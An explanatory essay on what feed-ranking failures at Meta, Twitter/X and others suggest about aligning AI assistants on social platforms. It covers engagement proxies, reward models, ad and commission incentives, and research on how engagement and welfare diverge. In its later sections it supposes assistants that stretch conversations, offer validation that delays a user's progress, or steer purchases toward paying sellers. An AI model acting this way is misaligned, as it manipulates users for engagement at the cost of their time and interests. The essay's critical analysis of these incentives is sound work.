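# What Feed Ranking Teaches About Aligning AI Assistants on Social Platforms

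## The feed, the assistant and the business they share

Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X and Snapchat use feed ranking to choose and order posts or videos for each user. The system that does this, called a recommender, uses a model trained on past behaviour. Since 2023 these companies have also added conversational AI to the same apps. This includes platform assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks, and AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona that the platform or its users create more for conversation than for tasks.

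Feeds and assistants both raise what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to do what is good for the people it serves and not just something that looks similar in the metrics. The trouble often starts with a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of the one that matters. Feeds have used proxies for more than a decade, with billions of users, and both outsiders and the platforms' own staff have learned a fair amount about how they go wrong. Platform assistants have a much shorter record. Because an assistant has the same owner as the feed and sits in the same app, it may repeat some of the feed's history, but how much depends on what else the two share.

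### How a feed ranker works

When someone opens Instagram, the platform has very little time to pick a few dozen items from many millions. No model could evaluate them all carefully in that time, so the platform narrows them down in stages, each slower and more accurate than the one before.

The first step is retrieval, in which fast, rough methods gather perhaps a few thousand candidates. These include new posts from friends and followed accounts, posts that people with similar histories liked, and videos whose numerical descriptions are close to those of videos the user has watched. Anything retrieval misses cannot appear in the feed, however good it is.

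A larger model then predicts reactions. For each candidate it estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it, hide it or watch to the end. The model learned to do so from logs of what people did with earlier posts. Platforms call that sort of recorded behaviour (clicks, replies, time spent, return visits) engagement. Next the value model, a formula that turns the predicted reactions into one number, scores each candidate. A simplified version looks like this:

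score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + w₄ × expected watch time − w₅ × P(hide)

The probabilities come from data, while people at the company choose the weights, w₁ to w₅.

The platform sorts posts by score to draft the feed, then filters revise it. Enforcement classifiers, which are models that detect content breaking the platform's rules, remove posts or move them down, though some of this happens earlier to save effort. Other filters keep one account from filling the screen, and the ad system inserts ads that it ranks separately.

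Language models have recently come into wider use in this pipeline. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that a large language model now processes every public Reels and feed post on Instagram to identify attributes ranging from topic to tone, and that both ranking and rule enforcement can use the results. By the third quarter, Instagram had also switched from scoring short videos one at a time to scoring whole sequences of them together, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of Meta's October earnings call.

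Engineers use A/B tests to decide which of these changes to keep. They give the new ranker to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with that of a group who kept the old version. If the chosen measures go up, they ship the change. The gains are tiny. Even the Reels change that Li described as the largest single-release ranking improvement to date raised sessions on Instagram by only 0.15%.

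Detecting an effect that small takes an enormous experiment. By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² people, where σ is the spread of the measure between users and δ is the difference to detect. If the spread in sessions is about as large as the average, detecting a 0.15% change takes 16 × (1/0.0015)², or roughly seven million people per group. Instagram has two billion daily users, so it can run many such tests at once. A feed therefore gets its character from a long series of very small decisions, and nobody may ever have decided what kind of product they should add up to.

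### How an assistant works

Developers first pretrain an assistant's neural network on a vast body of text, adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). This makes the network fluent and well informed but not particularly inclined to help. If given a question, it may well continue with three more questions. Fine-tuning mostly fixes this. The developers train the network further on sample conversations in which the assistant behaves as they would like.

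Imitation only goes so far, since people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons. Human raters, or another AI model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and from a large number of such choices the developers train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers. In the standard version, training sets the scores r so that

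P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means about 88%.

In reinforcement learning the assistant then writes a great many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version, because the reward model's scores mean little for text unlike anything the raters saw. (Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the check can stand in for the reward model.)

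At this point, a social platform can also get scores by training a user-signal model, which predicts whether an answer will draw a given reaction from a live user, such as a thumbs-up or another message. The feed ranker's central task is the same kind of prediction, applied to posts instead of a chatbot's replies.

Once the model is in the app, the company steers it further with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software puts before every conversation. Memory adds notes about the user from earlier conversations. Filters check messages to and from the model. The company can A/B test any of these as it tests a feed.

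Unlike an assistant, a feed ranker computes its scores each time someone opens the app, so an engineer can log the score of any post and change a weight the same afternoon. An assistant's scores shape the model during training, and the resulting tendency is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can look up how much weight the finished model gives to pleasing the user.

### The systems in late 2026

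Meta AI has the widest reach. Meta (2025) put the assistant's audience at more than a billion people a month, though *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) pointed out that the figure includes activity across all the company's apps. According to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026), the assistant runs on Muse Spark, a model from the unit that Meta reorganised under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

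Muse is a separate product from Muse Spark. It is an agent, an assistant that acts on its user's behalf over many steps, and Meta launched it on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's launch statement (2026), it can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate, it keeps working after the user closes the app, and it asks before it sends an email or buys something. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These options make it somewhat like a character. In *Meta keeps trying to make digital assistants happen*, Hutchinson (2026) recalled without much enthusiasm that Meta had tried something very similar in 2015 with an assistant called M. More than 10 million people in the US and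 Canada set up Muse within about six weeks.

Meta also offers AI characters. It introduced the first in 2023 and a year later opened AI Studio, a tool that lets users make their own. Meta researchers have described training such characters to be more engaging. The assistant on X is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which announced version 4.5 in July 2026, according to the investor site Webull. People can use Grok privately, or publicly by tagging it in a reply. Snapchat's My AI, which Snap opened to all users in April 2023, appears in the chat list alongside the user's friends.

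Meta reports on its assistants in much the same terms as on its feeds. On the October call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that time per person on Meta AI had doubled since the new models began to arrive in April. He credited a newer model, Muse Wonder, with better answers in Muse and with more activity and higher retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Meta therefore measures time spent on its assistant, but the metrics an executive picks out for investors may not be the ones its engineers train on.

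### How each one earns

The feed makes money by selling attention. The Korea Daily's *Meta 3Q earnings* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Ad income is the number of ads shown times the average price. The number rose 10% from the year before and the price rose 14%, for a combined increase of about 25%, close to the 26% growth that Meta reported. The number of ads depends on how long people stay and how densely Meta places the ads. Li told analysts in July that revenue depends on delivering "engaging experiences" and making money from the engagement. An extra ten minutes of scrolling brings in money and costs Meta little to serve.

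An extra ten minutes of conversation with an assistant, taken alone, loses money. The platform has to run a large model for every word of a reply that serves one person, whereas a language model can read an Instagram post once for everybody who will see it. An agent that works for hours in the background costs even more. Zuckerberg conceded in October that Muse uses a great deal of computing for now, but he expects its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. If cost were the only consideration, a platform should prefer short answers, small models and users who get what they came for and leave, which is the opposite of the feed's incentive.

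But conversations help the ad business even when they contain no ads. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads they see elsewhere. In the company's example, a person who chats with Meta AI about hiking may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. Someone who asks an assistant which boots to buy directly states an interest that an ad model would otherwise have to infer from signals such as clicks and purchases. These signals are very sparse among the billions of daily interactions with ads, according to Meta's engineering post about its ad-ranking model GEM (Meta, 2025).

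Meta has promised not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads, but the promise does not mention recommended posts. Chats on WhatsApp do not affect personalisation in other apps unless the user has linked the accounts. Users can opt out only by not using the AI, as MacRumors (2025) reported, and the change did not at first apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta AI has since gained an incognito mode whose contents Meta says it cannot see. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reports that, outside that mode, Meta can still use the data people share with it for both AI training and ad targeting.

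This source of income gives Meta an incentive to encourage talk that reveals people's plans and wants, which is a little different from encouraging more talk. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised both possibilities with Roytburg. She said that a chatbot might nudge people to disclose things that make them easier to target, and that Meta now had more reason to keep them chatting. She was describing incentives, not reporting that Meta AI does either.

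In its launch statement, Meta promised that Muse does not share conversations with the company's ad systems. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg's plans for the Muse business included an option for users to connect the agent to the rest of Meta to improve the personalisation of content and ads.

Meta told Roytburg in October 2025 that ads would not appear inside conversations with its assistant. However, Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the privacy policy that followed in December covers the use of data to personalise ads within Meta's AI features as well as outside them. The policy allows ads in the chat, but that does not mean Meta has built them. Zuckerberg did not include them when he listed ways to earn money from Muse in the translated October call.

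Other companies have gone further. OpenAI shows ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes labelled boxes at the bottom of the chat that are separate from the reply and don't appear in conversations about health or politics. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was testing more ads, including display ads. Among the social platforms, Snap tried sponsored links in My AI in 2023, and Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay for a place in Grok's suggestions.

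Ads make longer chats more profitable, as they do longer sessions on a feed, because more turns make room for more ads, provided that each ad earns more than the computing costs. They also create a temptation to put advertising in the answer itself, which a feed does not have. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, described research on undisclosed advertising in chatbot replies, in which many participants indicated that the AI had influenced their decisions. That finding is based on self-reports and concerns hidden ads, whereas ChatGPT's ads appear in labelled boxes.

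Meta is betting mainly on commissions to make money from Muse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that the agent will stay free for most people, while businesses will pay a fee when it helps them complete a sale. Shopping is already its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. According to 凤凰网's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Zuckerberg intends to earn money from Muse sooner than Meta usually does from a new product.

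Zuckerberg also expects Muse to bring in more per user than the apps do. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) opens with this forecast. The apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user. Meta has not given a rate for the fee, but at 5%, a $200 order would yield $10, and thirty such orders a year would yield $300. That is a lot of shopping, though not an absurd amount for an agent that also buys flights. The forecast may also be more modest than it sounds. In the Chinese translation, Zuckerberg adds that the figure refers to what Muse users bring in across all of Meta's apps, which would include the ads they see in their feeds.

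A commission depends on a sale, however briefly the customer stays, so Meta has less reason to make Muse hold people's attention than it has with a feed. It has more reason to make Muse turn questions into purchases and favor sellers who pay. When Meta tested shopping in Meta AI in March 2026, it declined to say whether its advertisers get priority in the recommendations, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users*. Zuckerberg said in July that he expects more of the company's AI products to work like its ad system, in which businesses pay for results, and he spoke of building "a robust auction". If fees ever influence which shop Muse suggests, the agent will contain a recommender whose value model includes the commission.

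Subscriptions look like the healthiest option, since people presumably stop paying for something that does not help them. A flat fee even gives the company a reason to limit use. But Meta plans to charge Muse users who want more tokens or more advanced models, and a price that rises with use again gives the company a reason to increase it.

### From the feed to the assistant

The idea that feeds could teach something about AI alignment is older than these products. Around 2019, Vendrov and Nixon wrote the essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for effective altruists, people who try to work out where effort does the most good. They argued that making recommenders serve their users better would also help with aligning artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. They wrote that the best-known feeds optimise measures such as clicks and time spent, which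 are only weakly related to what users care about. An aligned recommender would aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

Vendrov and Nixon argue that the work would have a wider benefit because both kinds of system share technical problems. Both have to withstand manipulation, and recommenders already face intelligence agencies and commercial spammers, who test them harder than any internal test. Both also need to learn people's values from language, make the most of human feedback that is plentiful but uneven in quality, explain themselves, and ask what a person really meant. Recommenders offer a place to try solutions on billions of people now, with quick results. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the larger problem, and they gave about a 30% chance that their model of the world was wrong in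 a way that would badly undermine the analysis.

They raised most of the objections themselves. One was that success with feeds might create false confidence in methods that stop working on more capable systems. Another was that a tool that can reduce anger can also be used to increase it. The objection they took most seriously was that companies would do the work anyway, for profit, so outside help would add little. In 2021, after a commenter objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", though they did not think the main argument depended on it.

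Seven years later, some of the influence runs from assistants to feeds. The essay described a recommender that would let users state their goals in ordinary language. Instagram now has a page where people tune their recommendations with written prompts. Language models, the technology behind the assistants, made this practical. Meta also uses these models' understanding of content to increase the time people spend on its platforms, which is more or less the dual use the essay warned about.

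Vendrov and Nixon were concerned with shared solutions. The claim that failures are also shared needs a separate argument, because two systems can have the same owner and the same proxy and still fail for unrelated reasons. A workable test is to identify the cause of a feed failure and check whether it is also present in the assistant.

Clickbait headlines, which promise more than the article delivers, did well in feeds because the ranker counted clicks, readers click before they know what an article is worth, and publishers who noticed this got more reach by writing such headlines. An assistant has no publishers competing for a place in its replies, so clickbait in its old form should not carry over. But if training rewards the assistant for getting the user to send another message, reinforcement learning may affect the model as competition affected publishers, and replies may start to end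 by hinting at one more thing the user ought to know. The training signal is the place to check for this problem.

The test is only as reliable as the explanation of why a feed failed, and those explanations are often disputed. It also cannot find failures that have no counterpart in a feed. Such failures are most likely where assistants differ from feeds. Four of these differences matter a good deal, though none is absolute.

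A feed selects from what people have posted, so the worst it can show is the worst thing somebody posted. An assistant can write new sentences tailored to one person. Feeds are moving in this direction too. Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta's image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the apps.

The assistant also talks to users in private, except for Grok's public replies on X. Other users can see, answer and report a bad post, and researchers can collect it, but usually only the user sees a bad conversation, and that user may be the person least able to judge it. Incognito modes protect the user from the company, but they also prevent the company from noticing that something has gone wrong.

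Every change to a feed's ranking also changes what creators make, and much of the damage comes from how they adapt. An assistant has no outside creators competing for reach through it, but shopping agents may bring the problem back, with merchants in place of creators.

Finally, people usually come to an assistant with a request, which sets a standard for judging the reply. Someone scrolling through a feed has stated no aim, so the platform has to rely almost entirely on behaviour. AI characters mostly lack such a standard too, since a chat for its own sake has no task to complete. Muse has one only part of the time, because Meta designed it to make suggestions unprompted. An agent that sends the first message needs a rule for deciding what is worth sending, which is again a ranking problem.

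## Engagement as a measure of what people want

The earliest recommenders asked people what they liked. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, which sorted posts on the discussion network Usenet, let readers rate a post with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. But designers had trouble getting people to rate everything they read or watched, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop for platform managers, researchers and journalists. So designers turned to things people did anyway, such as clicking on a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories from each reader's click history.

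Behaviour also suits the decisions a feed has to make. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) reports that Twitter, now X, has about 42 million daily users, who write some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each. The company wants to keep them entertained, but that aim is too vague to settle whether a football clip or a cousin's holiday photos should go on top. The platform can, however, put a number on the chance that a user will click on each post, and check its prediction within seconds.

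Clicks reward clickbait, which Partnership on AI describes as entirely a matter of the difference between what users click and what they value. YouTube tried to close that gap in 2012 by replacing clicks with watch time as its main sign of a good recommendation. A misleading thumbnail still attracts clicks, but a viewer who leaves after ten seconds adds almost no watch time. The change dealt with the crudest clickbait but introduced a bias toward videos that are long or hard to stop watching. A viewer who watches for an hour and regrets it adds far more watch time than one who learns how to fix a tap in two minutes. YouTube has since tried to define satisfaction as more than time spent, partly by surveying viewers.

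### How the weights decide

The weights in a value model can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the ranker gives a user a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like and a comment each count for 1, A goes first:

A: 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11
B: 1 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.07

If a comment counts for 15, B wins easily:

A: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25
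B: 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49

The order reverses when a comment is worth more than three likes. Both rankings use the same posts, user and predictions, so better predictions would not help anyone choose between them. The sum also counts congratulations and insults the same way, since both are comments.

A weight of 15 is realistic. In January 2018, Facebook gave a like one point and a text comment 15 to 30 points, depending on its length, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked company documents.

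### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook adopted those weights to try to make the feed better for people, though it had business reasons too. In late 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and that December the company drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", according to Metz of CNN Business, who saw internal documents. In January Zuckerberg announced that his product teams would stop focusing on relevant content and start "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would also give priority to posts that spark conversations.

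Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from leaked documents that Facebook measured the success of the change with a point system. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

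Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing, above all of video, did less for people's well-being than contact with others. He expected time spent to fall, and it did. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. The company had accepted a fall in time spent, a cruder measure, to improve one that it had good reason to think was closer to what people valued, and the new measure still did not match what users said.

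A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At 15 points per comment and one per like, the comments alone would be worth 240,000 likes, before any adjustment for how well the commenters knew each other. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while posts about animals and self-care struggled.

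Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers also concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team told them that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. The figure is the party's estimate, and parties have other reasons to go negative. Facebook had demoted publishers in general, even combative ones. Breitbart, a hard-right news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the same period, while ABC News lost 12%. The complaint was about which of the publishers' posts still reached users.

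The angry-face emoji attracted much of the publicity. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the same weight applied to "Love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry". This is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger, but a weaker defense of the formula, because a post that enraged people still got five points per angry face, however many hearts went to other posts. Facebook cut the emoji weight to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and later stopped counting "Angry" at all.

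Facebook's public replies mostly addressed the charge that it had divided society. In the statement reported in Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'*, the company repeated that the aim was to encourage conversations between family and friends, and added that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some other countries. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, but did not discuss the weights. Facebook may well be right that a ranking change did not cause the country's divisions, but its data scientists had claimed only that the formula changed what people saw and what publishers chose to write. In August 2021, after long internal disagreement, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis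 on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

### When longer sessions mean less

Publishers who learned to game the formula account for part of that failure. But engagement can mislead a platform even if nobody games it and the platform wants only what is good for its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a small mathematical model. Its opening example is a party where a guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host refills the bowl, though the guest might have preferred the host to take it away.

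In the model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when the impulsive self is not hooked does the reflective self get to decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
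- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper's word for this quality is moreishness.

The user first spends a stretch of time on the platform that the reflective self wants. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v̄ − W. Then comes an overrun, in which the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two together gives

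welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Users know roughly what a visit is worth to them, so if welfare would be negative they stay away, and both quantities are zero.

Both formulas contain p/(1 − p), but it adds to session length and subtracts from welfare. With W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5, for instance, they give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
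|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat hard to put down | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will stand | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same session length. An A/B test that measured only session length would favour both changes equally over the starting point, although one raises users' welfare by half and the other reduces it to zero. If the platform makes its content any more moreish than in the fourth row, users quit altogether. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the highest engagement leaves users with zero welfare.

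Moreish content can also be good. In another of their examples, the value of each item rises along with its pull on the impulsive self. Suppose v̄ = 1.5 + p, with W and q as in the first row. Welfare then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7 at sessions of roughly 12 items, and up to that point engagement is an excellent guide. A platform that keeps increasing engagement will reach sessions of 24 items, where welfare has fallen to zero. An engineer who checked engagement against user welfare early on would find that the metric worked, and might reasonably stop checking.

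The platform in this model sells no ads, so a subscription would not solve the problem by itself. The mistake is treating behaviour as preference. An outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if they had data only on clicks and time spent.

The model proves that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. It assumes that items are independent of each other and that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it. It also measures welfare by what people want on reflection, which some people would dispute. Someone who plans to read about economics but watches dogs on skateboards instead has not necessarily made a mistake.

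### What users said about their own feeds

Finding out whether the gap exists on a real platform requires asking users about the posts the ranker picked for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranker would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, without labels and in random order, on the emotions the tweets expressed, the feelings they caused and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like them.

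Milli and colleagues randomised only the order of the tweets, although people sometimes describe the study as a randomised experiment. Every participant rated both timelines, so each person's ratings of the two can be compared. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

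The tweets selected by the ranker expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading the selected tweets, but also slightly happier, and they felt worse about their political opponents.

When people were asked the central question, whether they wanted to see such tweets, they rated the ranker's selection only 0.06 SD higher than an unranked one. For political tweets, they rated it 0.18 SD lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. These results fit the Kleinberg model fairly well, since there too engagement is a good guide to what people want for some content and a bad one for other content.

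The participants were paid online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. Stated preferences are also biased. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, anger fell, but people mostly saw less hostility toward their own side, while hostility toward the other side remained. The study recorded reactions to single tweets, so it could not establish lasting effects on political attitudes.

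The pattern seems to have continued after Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the basic values, such as tradition or caring, that posts in their feeds expressed. They compared these with the values each person claimed to hold, on a scale where 1 means the same order of priorities and −1 means the reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the ranker amplified scored −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

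Epstein and colleagues also looked for the cause in how people engaged with the posts. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replies didn't follow this pattern, apparently because people often reply to object. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so people who reply to posts they object to may be shown more of them. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened with comments on Facebook, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

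In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) fits findings like these into a general theory. She defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. She traces it to three mechanisms. Quick, emotional reactions are easier to observe and predict than considered judgments, so the algorithm learns mainly from them. Its choices then shape the behaviour it learns from next. Across millions of people, these loops add up to effects that nobody chose, which she says include polarisation and harm to teenagers' mental health.

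Lerman's paper presents no new data, and the existing research it draws on backs its claims unevenly. The audits of Twitter and X support the claim that engagement overrepresents reactive behaviour, at least for politics. For the feedback loops, she relies partly on MusicLab, an experiment in which participants could see which unknown songs others had downloaded. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which ones varied between identical runs, and quality predicted success poorly. This is good evidence that popularity can reinforce itself, but MusicLab had no personalised ranking. Her claim that polarisation and poor mental health share this origin is a hypothesis, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

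Reactive behaviour may dominate because platforms have more data on it, rather than because it is inherently more predictable. Platforms have enormous numbers of clicks and very few survey answers, and models better predict behaviour that appears more often in their training data. If scarcity is the problem, collecting more of users' considered judgments should narrow the gap. Lerman is more pessimistic. She argues that better prediction may make things worse, and that some values need limits on optimisation because adding them to the formula will not protect them. Her point about prediction seems right as long as the target stays the same, since a ranker that predicted comments perfectly would have found the BuzzFeed post faster.

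### The case for engagement

Platforms have decent reasons for using engagement anyway. It costs almost nothing to collect, every user supplies it, and it arrives in time to affect the next post. Surveys reach few people, and those who answer differ from those who don't. Few people use feed controls either, and platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted one. Organizations that sell no ads, including the BBC, also rely mainly on engagement, because a service can't benefit people who don't use it.

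Ranking by engagement also seems to beat not ranking at all. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably". The employee called the evidence nearly universal, since usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses engagement to justify optimising for engagement. The employee also argued that ranking had made friendship on Facebook less meaningful. Because a well-ranked feed hides dull acquaintances, people can add anyone as a friend without any downside, and they then share less that is personal. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

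The audits give better evidence that behaviour carries some information about what people want. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and what people liked and reposted on X matched the values they said they held. Economists also traditionally trust choices more than statements, because people who say they want more foreign news, for example, may be describing the person they would like to be. The evidence therefore supports keeping engagement as a signal, but treating some behaviour as much better evidence than other behaviour. Companies have begun to act on this. Meta has added a model trained on survey answers to the ranking of Facebook Reels, according to PPC Land.

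### What to expect of an assistant

If a company judges an assistant by session length, message count and return visits, the evidence from feeds supports fairly specific predictions, none of which depends on the company having bad intentions.

Session length should mislead most when people come with a task. Someone with a single question wants one good answer and then to leave. In the Kleinberg model this means q = 0, so everything after the answer is overrun. Suppose the answer is worth 4 and the time for each exchange is worth 1. A visit with one exchange is then worth 3 to the user. If the assistant prolongs the visit by three exchanges, the session is four times as long and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that, the user would have done better to stay away. A more useful assistant can therefore waste more of people's time before they give up on it.

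Bad answers can also lengthen conversations, because the user has to rephrase the question. Zuckerberg told investors that time per person on Meta AI had doubled, but the increase could have come from better answers, more tasks, or chats that were harder to end.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves idea to repeated interactions and gives examples with chatbots. A student may gain from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick reply. A therapy chatbot may keep people talking longer by offering validation that delays their progress. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage, the impulsive self determines how long the interaction lasts, and the algorithm learns from both.

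Users can teach such a system what they want, but only by turning down things that tempt them. If the tempting kind of reply holds a user for ten minutes and the useful kind for four, the user has to refuse the tempting kind more than 60% of the time before the useful kind produces more engagement. People who do not think far enough ahead will find this too much effort and end up with replies that serve the algorithm's objective. Shirali shows that a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to register disinterest, greatly reduces the effort. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a thumbs-down button could be worth having even if few people press it, as long as the company gives it substantial weight.

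Return visits should be a better guide to what people want than session length, because opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than sending one more message. But in the model, people come back whether a visit is worth a great deal or almost nothing, so high retention rules out only the worst case. Retention is also less informative when the assistant starts the conversation, as Muse can, because a notification may be part of why the person came back.

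The evidence on replies suggests caution about counting messages. People write back to an assistant to thank it, correct it or argue with it, and a user-signal model that predicts only whether another message will come doesn't distinguish between these. A company that gives that prediction a large weight should expect its assistant to provoke people more and leave more answers incomplete. Copying or saving an answer may be closer to a repost, a sign that the person wanted the content, but this is a guess based on how people behave on X.

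Averages are likely to hide harm that is concentrated in a few cases. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking looked slightly better than no ranking overall, but not when they examined political tweets separately. An assistant could likewise score well across millions of requests for recipes and homework help while doing badly in a small share of conversations, perhaps those in which someone is lonely, angry or looking for agreement. A company would have to measure those conversations separately to notice the problem.

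When a user asks for something specific, the company can check whether the code ran or the user got the right flight, and give that result more weight than the length of the conversation. These predictions should therefore hold most strongly for AI characters.

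## How a social chatbot is trained to raise engagement

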